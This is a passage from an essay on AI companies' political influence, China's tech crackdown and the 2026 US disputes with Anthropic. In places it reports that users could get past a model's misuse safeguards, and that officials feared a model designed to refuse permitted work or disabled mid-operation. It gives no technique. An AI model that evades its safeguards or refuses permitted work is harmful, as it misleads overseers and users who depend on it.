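AI companies also became cautious about spending openly. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed election records in late October. It found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In October OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

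Altman may be right about elections, but winning them is not the only way to influence legislators. White thinks much of the crypto committees' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent on attacks against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, even if nobody spent money against her. So officials can anticipate attack advertisements just as they anticipate a fall in investment, and their silence alone does not show which they fear. The networks have also been active in state elections (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*), and state legislators have written most of the laws so far.

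### An early map of the channels

Money and votes are the visible part of the companies' political activity. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied the less visible part in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by interviewing experts about how companies might bring about regulatory capture. The paper defines regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

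They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people at European or British organisations. They did not approach anyone who was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, asked which ones mattered most in AI policy, and invited them to add others.

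Interviewees most often named agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss. Advocacy came next (13), followed by influence through academics (10), control of the information that officials receive (9), the prestige of AI companies and their leaders (7) and influence through the media (7). Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas the older theory associated with the economist George Stigler holds that established firms ask for heavy regulation to keep out competitors. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

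The counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any law. The sample is also small, and the interviews took place before every event in this section. Wei and colleagues named private threats as a possible channel but did not discuss them further because they considered such threats less relevant in the United States. None of their main categories covers officials who, unprompted, fear losing investment. Interviewees could have added this, but people given a list will mostly discuss what is on it. So the findings are a useful guide to instrumental power but hardly cover structural power.

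Campaign money may be the wrong thing to watch, because agenda-setting and control of information work best before a bill reaches a public vote. The AI companies also did best at that stage. They lost 99 to 1 on the Senate floor but got much of what they wanted in the amendments to RAISE, which few voters followed.

### Firms that ask for rules

The experts' worry about weak rules does not apply to every company. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, opposed the moratorium and funded Public First, while people closely connected to OpenAI funded the other side. In the Bores race, more money came from the side that wanted more regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

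A company may ask for regulation because it believes in it, but it may also expect the rules to cost its rivals more. Anthropic had published safety frameworks before California required them, so it had to do less to comply with SB 53 than a company starting from nothing. Stigler's theory that firms seek regulation to keep newcomers out fits Anthropic's support less well, because the American frontier laws exempt small developers and put the heaviest duties on the largest. A company may also support a mild rule to prevent a harsher one, as OpenAI perhaps did when it welcomed the amended RAISE Act.

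Whatever the motive, the split weakens the companies' structural power. An official who hears from five developers that a law will drive them away can do little to check the claim. If one of the five says publicly that it can operate under the law, she has good reason to doubt the others. Hacker and Pierson's observation about mixed signals applies here, except that this signal comes from a firm that knows the costs firsthand. The split leaves the companies' instrumental power mostly intact, since each camp can still hire lobbyists and fund candidates.

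### Ball's case against a single regulator

If companies have this much influence, they could also influence a powerful federal agency, so creating one is not an obvious remedy. Dean Ball, who later helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, proposed an alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that a central regulator is a poor choice for reasons of "both practicality and political economy": agencies adapt too slowly, and a single regulator would be open to capture because every interested party would know whom to pressure.

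Ball would instead have the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and companies that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The bodies would compete, and the government would supervise them to prevent a race to the lowest standard. Ball would also have the bodies judge whole companies instead of individual models, because a threshold based on computing power soon covers models that are no longer at the frontier. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

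The proposal fits Lindblom's early work, since Ball describes AI safety as a problem to "muddle through" and prefers several competing overseers to one comprehensive plan. The proposal's lawsuit protection is also an inducement in the sense of Lindblom's later work, because the government offers companies legal immunity in return for safety work that it has chosen not to command.

The certifying bodies Ball proposes would also depend on the companies they certify. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities and could take their business elsewhere. Ball relies on government supervision to keep certifiers from favoring their customers, but that gives companies a reason to capture the supervisors. Competition might make one certifier's failure less damaging than a central agency's, provided that the certifiers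 don't all compete to please the same few companies.

The FRONTIER Act adopts the idea of licensed private assessors but would make them compulsory for the largest developers, and its sponsors' summary includes no promise of protection from lawsuits in return. It would also require the government's auditors to report every year on whether the assessors were still independent of the AI industry.

### Dependence or spending?

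Campaign money explains the least about how AI companies shape their rules. Leading the Future did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 or when the moratorium failed. After it began spending, California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier laws, and in November it lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Public First did no better. The companies' lobbying, expertise and access have had more visible results, particularly in the amendments.

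The three state laws offer some support for the dependence explanation. California and New York, which have the most AI business to lose, both weakened their bills, while Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. But Illinois also acted last, when AI had become less popular and legislators could see that the two earlier laws had not driven companies out. Three states are too few to separate these explanations.

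Voters have also begun to reject the investment. Stan reports that they voted against AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. The Democrat who won in South Carolina had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that opposition to data centres helped shape several key races. Automatic punishment works only if voters blame officials for lost investment. Where voters would rather the investment went elsewhere, a local official risks more by approving a data centre than by losing one. This affects governors and presidents less, since they also worry about tax revenue, share prices and China, and a voter who opposes a data centre next door may still resent a recession.

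The most useful documents would be the successive drafts of SB 53 and RAISE, compared with the dates of the companies' letters and meetings. If Hochul's staff removed the ban on risky releases after a lobbyist supplied the wording, access explains the change. But if her budget office had already warned of lost jobs, in a forecast that did not rely on the companies' figures, dependence explains it better. Polis's files on the Colorado law might show whether he feared that the state would lose in court, that employers would leave the state, or both.

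The next Congress will provide another test. If the FRONTIER Act loses its audits and emergency powers mainly in committees whose members received AI money, spending will look more important than it does now. If members who received nothing, and whom neither network has threatened, weaken the same provisions because they fear losing investment, Lindblom's explanation will look stronger. Before the votes begin, researchers should record what each member received and whether Leading the Future supported or attacked them.

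## China's campaign against its technology firms

American officials softened several AI laws after companies objected, but Chinese officials deferred much less to their own technology companies between 2020 and 2023. They halted a record share sale by Ant Group, fined Alibaba and Didi, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Lindblom argued that governments must look after business because they depend on private investment. If so, this campaign should have been very hard to carry out, which makes it the strongest apparent counterexample to his argument.

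### Four targets

Ant, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. Its shares were due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, after a $34.5 billion offering. Jack Ma, who founded both companies, had recently criticised China's financial regulators. Regulators summoned him and two senior executives, and on 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites two listing rules and a change in regulation that might mean Ant no longer qualified, but it cites no offence. Ant apologised that night, according to the Taipei Times' *Ant Group’s IPO in HK, Shanghai postponed*.

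The central bank then made Ant put its financial businesses into a holding company and open its payment app to competitors. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023 (Chen, *Ant Group will buy back shares to ease investor pressure*, 2023). Regulators closed the case that July with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million). Ant promised to comply "in all earnestness and sincerity" (Insurance Journal, *China Ends Ant Group’s Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M*, 2023).

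In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4 per cent of its 2019 revenue in China, under the Anti-Monopoly Law for forcing merchants to sell exclusively on its platform. They also required it to submit compliance reports for three years. In its stock exchange filing, *Administrative Penalty Decision of Anti-Monopoly Investigation*, Alibaba wrote that it accepted the penalty "with sincerity". According to Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, the decision came only four days after the formal charges because Alibaba had given up its right to comment, defend itself or have a hearing.

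The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in mid-2021, reportedly after officials had warned it to wait. Within days the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity review. A year later it fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each, under three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Two of those laws took effect only after the review began. The regulator said Didi kept breaking them once they were in force, so the fine was not simply retroactive, but new legislation would rarely reach an American company so quickly. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) translates answers in which an official accused Didi of "feigning compliance" but kept the findings on national security secret. Didi had left the New York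 Stock Exchange before the fine, with the approval of more than 90 per cent of the shareholders who voted.

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued the tutoring ban of July 2021 through their general offices. The ban involved neither a fine nor a new statute. *Action taken to ease burden on students* (Zou, 2021) explains that companies teaching school subjects had to become non-profits and could no longer advertise or raise money from the public. Many of the companies closed. The sector had been worth an estimated 475 billion yuan and had employed more than 10 million people, according to Cao's *China's education crossroads*.

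### What the campaign cost

Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Baidu and JD.com lost about $1.1 trillion of market value in Hong Kong between November 2020 and July 2023, according to Reuters figures in ThePrint's *Beijing’s regulatory crackdown wipes over $1 trillion off Chinese tech giants*. A Bloomberg estimate published in The Citizen in 2022 put the loss across Hong Kong's main technology index at $2.1 trillion. It measures the loss from the index's record high, and the article attributes the loss partly to a slowing economy and the risk that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies.

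A company can invest more even as its share price falls, though. Chen reports that Ant's value dropped by almost 70 per cent after 2020, but that the company spent 20.5 billion yuan on research and development in 2022, twice as much as in 2019.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, provides the best evidence on start-ups. It compares 41 industries in which the big platforms had been active with 127 in which they had not, in the year before and the year after new antitrust guidelines took effect in February 2021. Relative to the other industries, the platform industries had 22.66 per cent fewer venture investments a month and 17.37 per cent fewer new firms. Early-stage funding fell most, and capital did not appear to have simply moved abroad.

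These are relative declines, and the raw averages in an earlier version, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), give a rather different impression.

| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investments, platform industries | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| Venture investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 |
| New firms, platform industries | 5.91 | 2.90 |
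| New firms, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 |

Most of the gap in investment comes from growth in the other industries. Multiplying the averages by the number of industries gives about 630 investments a month before the guidelines and 780 after, a rise of roughly a quarter. The count leaves out the platforms' own investments and the industries that Beijing had long favoured, and it weights small and large investments equally. Still, it suggests that investors mostly moved away from the platforms rather than stopped investing.

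The number of new firms fell across the economy, by a third even in industries where the platforms had not been active. The campaign may have frightened founders in those industries too, in which case the comparison understates the harm. The pandemic or the slowing economy could also explain the drop.

The fines probably did little of the damage, because a fine for past conduct takes a company's money but does not lower the return on its next project. Investors invest less if they expect more fines or stricter rules, just as the owner in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model does when she expects a higher tax. Rong and colleagues also attribute the decline to uncertainty about what regulators would allow.

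The tutoring ban did much more visible harm. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Biting the hand that teaches*, found that within four months tutoring firms' online job postings fell by 89 per cent, the number of new firms halved and closures tripled. They estimate that the ban eliminated 3 million job openings in that time and reduced value-added tax revenue by at least 11 billion yuan over 18 months. The paper presents the 3 million as lost jobs, but its data cover advertised vacancies, and the authors' own summary, *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, describes them as openings. Arts and sports tutoring, which the policy encouraged, also shrank, partly because the same people often owned both academic and non-academic tutoring firms.

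### The retreat

On 16 March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's financial stability committee. The committee told regulators to finish the "rectification" of large platforms as soon as possible and to be careful with any policy that might shrink the economy, according to Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022). It also promised "standard, transparent, and predictable regulation", which made sense if uncertainty had been deterring investors. Shanghai's main share index rose 3.48 per cent that day. In May Liu publicly supported the platforms and their plans to list shares, but regulators still fined Didi in July.

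A year later the authorities closed the remaining big cases by fining Ant and a Tencent payments affiliate. They also announced that the crackdown was drawing to a close (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). In August 2024 the antitrust regulator declared that Alibaba's three years of rectification were over.

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping told a meeting of private business leaders that it was a "prime time" for private enterprise, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). RIETI, a Japanese research institute, counted 31 entrepreneurs at the meeting, many from fields such as chips, AI and robotics. Jack Ma attended, as did Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. RIETI describes the meeting as partly an attempt to make entrepreneurs more willing to invest.

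Regulators kept punishing large companies. In July 2026 they ordered the travel company Trip.com to pay 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its dominance over hotels. The company promised "thorough self-reflection" (Xinhua, *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy*, 2026). In September they were investigating units of Meituan and Alibaba, even though the economy was slowing (The Straits Times, *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations*, 2026).

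### China's AI companies

The government treats its AI companies as assets to build up and keep. In mid-2026 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover transferring models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. Within days DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration required to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

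Beijing also vetoed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents. Controls like these make exit harder, which should weaken automatic punishment. But people may invest less in a start-up if they doubt that they can later sell it to a foreign buyer.

### Did the state win, or did it relent?

The campaign can be read as proof that a government's dependence on business does not decide its policy. Ma lost control of Ant, Alibaba filed its reports, Didi delisted from the New York Stock Exchange, and the Party stayed in power. On this reading, officials offered reassurance in 2022 because they had finished most of what they set out to do. The newsletter Sinocism took a similar view at the time and predicted that the rules would stay and officials would carry them out better. The penalty against Trip.com also fits this reading, because a government that had come to fear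 its platforms would be unlikely to open a new case against one in 2026.

Lindblom's defenders can answer that investment fell, growth suffered and the state relented, so the punishment was only delayed. In *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground*, Levine and Li (2022) describe the March meeting as an urgent reaction to a plunging stock market and worsening forecasts. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada links the softer approach of 2023 to weak consumption, rising youth unemployment and other pressures.

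China had other reasons for a slump, including long pandemic lockdowns and a collapse in the property market. If these caused most of the slump, officials may have turned back to private business because they needed it more, not because it had punished them. Officials would still have depended on business, and the evidence for that dependence is considerably better than the evidence for punishment.

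### Disciplining a firm and doing without a sector

Both readings can be partly right, because a government can have power over a single firm and still depend on private investment. When regulators punished Didi, passengers could still use its app or a competitor's, and drivers could still find work. Ant and Alibaba kept operating under new conditions. A government can punish almost any company, however large, as long as the company has few ways to leave and other investors do not conclude that they are next.

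The government tried to do without the private tutoring industry but only partly succeeded, because parents still wanted tutoring after the state forbade the companies. *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that the policy increased both enrolment in private tutoring and household spending on it, and that poorer families suffered most.

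Beijing never tried to do without private investment altogether. State venture capital is a partial substitute, and it has grown faster than private venture capital since 2014, according to *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*. But these funds prefer more mature companies, and research published by ECGI, a corporate governance institute, suggests that they increase early-stage investment while discouraging the creation of new firms overall. If state money could easily have replaced private money, Xi would not have needed to hold his 2025 meeting.

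### What an authoritarian case can show

Lindblom wrote about elected governments in market systems. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, and the state owns the largest banks and many large companies, so it can order some of the investment that an American president has to induce. Lindblom's theory suggests that such a government would defer less to business. If Beijing had defied business without political harm, that would not have disproved his account of elected governments.

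The case is more informative if Beijing did give way, because it would then suggest that fear of unemployment, lost revenue or technological weakness can restrain officials even when voters cannot remove them. China can also help test the economic half of Lindblom's mechanism, the reaction of investors and employers to hostile policy, even if its politics are unlike other countries'. Hiring by tutoring firms collapsed at once and start-up funding shifted away from the platforms, so both groups do seem to react much as he described.

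Sixteen months passed between the halt to Ant's listing and the reassurance of March 2022. An elected government would probably have had to respond sooner, since few governors or presidents could ignore losses on that scale for so long. The 2026 dispute between the United States government and Anthropic is closer to the situation Lindblom had in mind.

Minutes and forecasts from before the March 2022 meeting would be the best evidence on why the state changed course. If they showed that officials blamed the campaign for lost investment, they would strongly support Lindblom's defenders. If officials were only completing a timetable set in 2021, the retreat would be little help in judging business power. Such records may stay closed for decades, but local enforcement of the tutoring ban is easier to study. Liu and colleagues built an index of how strictly officials enforced it, and Huang and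 colleagues estimated how its effect on hiring varied from city to city. If officials were most lenient where the most jobs and tax revenue were at stake, the state's dependence on business shaped the policy even under one-party rule. If the most exposed cities enforced the ban just as strictly, the state was more independent of the tutoring sector than Lindblom's defenders would expect.

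## The United States government against Anthropic in 2026

The Trump administration acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, even though it has to face voters, unlike China's leaders, and one of its advisers had said the country could not afford to lose the AI investment boom. In February it ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's AI model, Claude, because Anthropic would not drop two limits on military use. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for every customer.

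In February the government wanted Anthropic to provide something, and in June it wanted Anthropic to stop, so the two disputes test Lindblom's distinction between ordering firms to act and forbidding them to act.

### Two limits on military use

Dean Ball told the podcast host Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that Anthropic signed its first contract for classified work in June 2024 and that the Trump administration expanded it in July 2025. The contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. In the autumn of 2025, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

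Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing. It also worried that the law had not anticipated AI surveillance. Ball explains that agencies can already buy commercial data about Americans, but used to need expensive analysts to make sense of it. If AI does the analysis for almost nothing, the government can watch far more people without breaking any law.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but the Pentagon had "many other vendors". He gave the company three days to accept the new clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude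 without the limits. The supply-chain label implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military, while using the Act implied that the military could not do without it as a supplier.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. His formal determination of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

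The Pentagon's case rested on what might happen during a war. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call them for permission to make an exception to the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government similarly, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

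Anthropic's limits were only contract terms. The company could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. A commander would have good reason to object if a supplier had to approve operations by telephone, but Anthropic's limits did not require this. The Pentagon could also have avoided the problem by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

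### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. It filed both cases on 9 March. The case before Judge Rita Lin in California challenged his use of a law that lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers when an adversary might sabotage a national security system. That case also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. The other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

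On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate label under the 2018 act. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude but left Lin's injunction in place, because the injunction concerned different measures.

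The final rulings also favored opposite sides. On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

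The judges disagreed about how much suspicion was enough. Lin pointed out that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Only a lack of trust set Anthropic apart, and the Pentagon's own memorandum attributed that largely to the company's statements in the press. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, by contrast, Judge Neomi Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that justifies excluding a company, it applies to every frontier developer, and officials can choose which of them to distrust.

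On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. The September ruling does not revive the wider ban that Lin held unlawful.

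### The directive of 12 June

Relations had partly recovered by spring because the government wanted Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software. In April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

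Three days later, the White House telephoned Anthropic at about 1 p.m. and demanded that it disable both models within roughly 90 minutes, according to reports collected in eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

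The government said that hostile users might get around Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. The concern came from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and the supplier of much of its computing. eWeek reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent directly, and that the National Security Agency then confirmed the weakness. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said the government had acted reluctantly after Amodei played down the problem and refused to fix it.

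In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the threat. It described the weakness as narrow and said that models already on the market could find the same software flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would practically stop new releases. The company agreed that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

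Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. The National Security Agency's findings would be a useful check, especially if they compared Fable with other models, because the fact that someone could get past Fable's safeguards does not show how much more dangerous it was than the models that stayed on sale.

### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

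Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious weaknesses, staff for joint research and a "significant" amount of computing. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a weakness is.

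Mythos 5 remained available only to government-approved organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. According to Newsday, OpenAI said on 26 June that it would also temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government approved, at the administration's request.

The government therefore got both a repaired filter and a promise of an early look at the most important models from Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. But Anthropic had already been giving agencies models to test for nearly two years, and none of the published commitments removed the company's limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons.

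### How much rivals mattered

Like Didi's passengers, Anthropic's customers had alternatives. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February ban. In June, people who lost Fable could return to an older Claude model or use a competitor's. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have built much around it. Platform power, which Culpepper and Thelen attribute to users who would miss a service, was probably at its weakest.

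Anthropic's best technical argument, that other public models could find the same flaws, supports the same conclusion. If that is true, the directive did little for security, but it also disrupted customers less because they could use those models instead. The government might have hesitated much longer to issue the directive against a model that had been running hospitals' software for a year.

Replacing Claude inside the military was harder. It was part of a targeting system that American forces were using in the conflict with Iran, according to eWeek, and the Pentagon gave its offices up to 180 days to remove it. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it did not help during the phase-out. Officials probably would not have needed that threat if another vendor could have replaced Claude immediately.

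Mythos was even harder to replace. While government lawyers told a court that the military could not trust Anthropic, other officials were discussing how to use its most powerful model. Officials also restored Mythos to selected organisations before they let the public use the safer Fable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the first recipients operated and defended critical infrastructure. This suggests that the government depended on what the model could do, though officials may also have thought that a small group of known users posed less risk than the general public.

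### Would release limits stop the investment?

Ball thought the more serious danger was economic. Willison (2026) quotes the central part of Ball's late-June essay, *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*. Ball argues that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay reduces what they can earn. He adds that investors are paying for data centres because they expect customers all over the world, and that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve 100 companies chosen by the government.

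In early June Trump signed an order that let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, although companies could decline to take part. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on a model that will earn $250 million a week, after running costs, until rivals catch up twenty weeks from now. If the developer releases the model immediately, it earns $5 billion, for a profit of $1 billion. A three-week delay cuts that profit to $250 million, and a four-week delay eliminates it.

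But if the government holds every developer's models for four weeks, competitors also catch up four weeks later, and the company still gets its twenty good weeks. At 10 per cent annual interest, recovering its $4 billion four weeks later costs the company about $30 million, far less than the $1 billion it would lose if only its own model were delayed. Ball's argument about delay is therefore strongest when officials single out one company, or when foreign developers can sell to its customers while it waits.

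His point about the number of customers still holds despite this objection, because a company can sell to the whole world after a short delay but not under a permanent list of approved buyers.

*The Once and Future Fable 4* disagrees with Ball about the effect on development. It argues that uncertainty about release only modestly weakens the case for building better models, because developers have no real alternative and their high valuations let them bear the cost. Companies might respond by keeping their best models for internal use, in which case release limits would reduce both investment and danger less than their supporters hope.

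So far there is little sign of the punishment Lindblom described. In October the largest cloud companies still had enormous spending plans. This is only weak evidence against Ball, because the controls on Fable lasted less than three weeks and companies had ordered much of their equipment long before. If investors thought the episode was a one-off, they had little reason to cancel anything.

The ban's short duration also doesn't show that officials backed down because they feared for investment. Sacks had said at the start that it was up to Anthropic to fix the flaw, and the controls ended after the company trained a new filter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a similar reason when he lifted them. Dependence would be a better explanation if Treasury or Commerce had warned internally about lost investment, or had decided to lift the controls before the government finished testing the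 filter. Ball's warning is not enough evidence, since officials may never have acted on it.

### A public rule or officials' discretion

In January Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. The department could have declined to buy Claude on that ground, but the punishment went much further. Lin found that the law behind the designation she reviewed gave Hegseth no power to exclude Anthropic from other agencies, or to stop every defence contractor from dealing with it. The memorandum that justified the measures came after Trump and Hegseth had announced them.

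In June the government used an existing legal power in a new way. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that American export controls on AI had mainly covered chips and other hardware. The directive set no published standard that Anthropic could have met before it released Fable, and the order Trump had signed that month described government vetting as voluntary. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* criticises the system that followed, in which the White House approved individual users behind closed doors.

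Officials could answer that a dangerous model may cause harm while lawyers argue about procedure. That is a good argument for allowing immediate suspensions, but not for suspending a model without giving reasons or a prompt review. The FRONTIER Act, still before Congress, would at least specify when the commerce secretary could suspend a model.

Anthropic is an imperfect counterexample to Lindblom, because a government can have great power over a firm without giving the public any more control over it. Lindblom worried that elected governments could not make business serve purposes voters had chosen. The Trump administration showed that it could hurt a leading company, but according to Lin's findings, it did so in February largely to make an example of a critic.

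In the June dispute, the government acted after Amazon, one of the largest companies in the country, took its concerns directly to the Treasury secretary. Amazon may simply have been reporting a danger, and as an investor in Anthropic it had reasons not to harm the company. Still, few citizens' groups could have raised an alarm with such a senior official so quickly.

### The price of refusing

Before Lin's injunction, more than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic what the government's measures meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Other contractors feared similar treatment, and their trade associations supported Anthropic's case.

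Investors were less easily frightened, and in May, three months after the ban, they valued Anthropic at $965 billion. By then the injunction had limited the damage, and the company had many customers outside the government. A small firm that sold only to the military could not have taken the same risk.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public gave it another reason to make peace with the administration. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that open hostility could get in the way of the sale, as could the risk that officials would switch off its models again. In Lindblom's account, officials defer to companies because they fear how investors will react, but here the company had to worry about how investors would react if it angered officials.

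The two disputes still support Lindblom's distinction between forbidding and commanding. The government stopped Fable within a day, but in February it could not get Claude on the terms it wanted. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, so nobody knows whether a court would have let him order a company to supply a model without its usual limits. He also had less need to use the Act because OpenAI was willing to sell to the Pentagon.

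That willingness affects what other companies do next. Automatic punishment needs no coordination, but refusing a government's demand works much better if several companies do it together, because a company that refuses alone loses the contract to any competitor that accepts. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity. If the full D.C. Circuit leaves the September ruling in place, the next company to refuse such a clause will risk an official label as well as the loss of the contract.

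## Whether mistakes that favour business are harder to correct

Officials can act quickly when they already have the legal power, as when the US government restricted Fable three days after Anthropic released it. Most policy mistakes take longer to fix, because someone has to notice the mistake, persuade others and get a new rule past everyone who can block it. If companies can block more corrections than other people can, mistakes that favour business will last longer than mistakes that hurt it.

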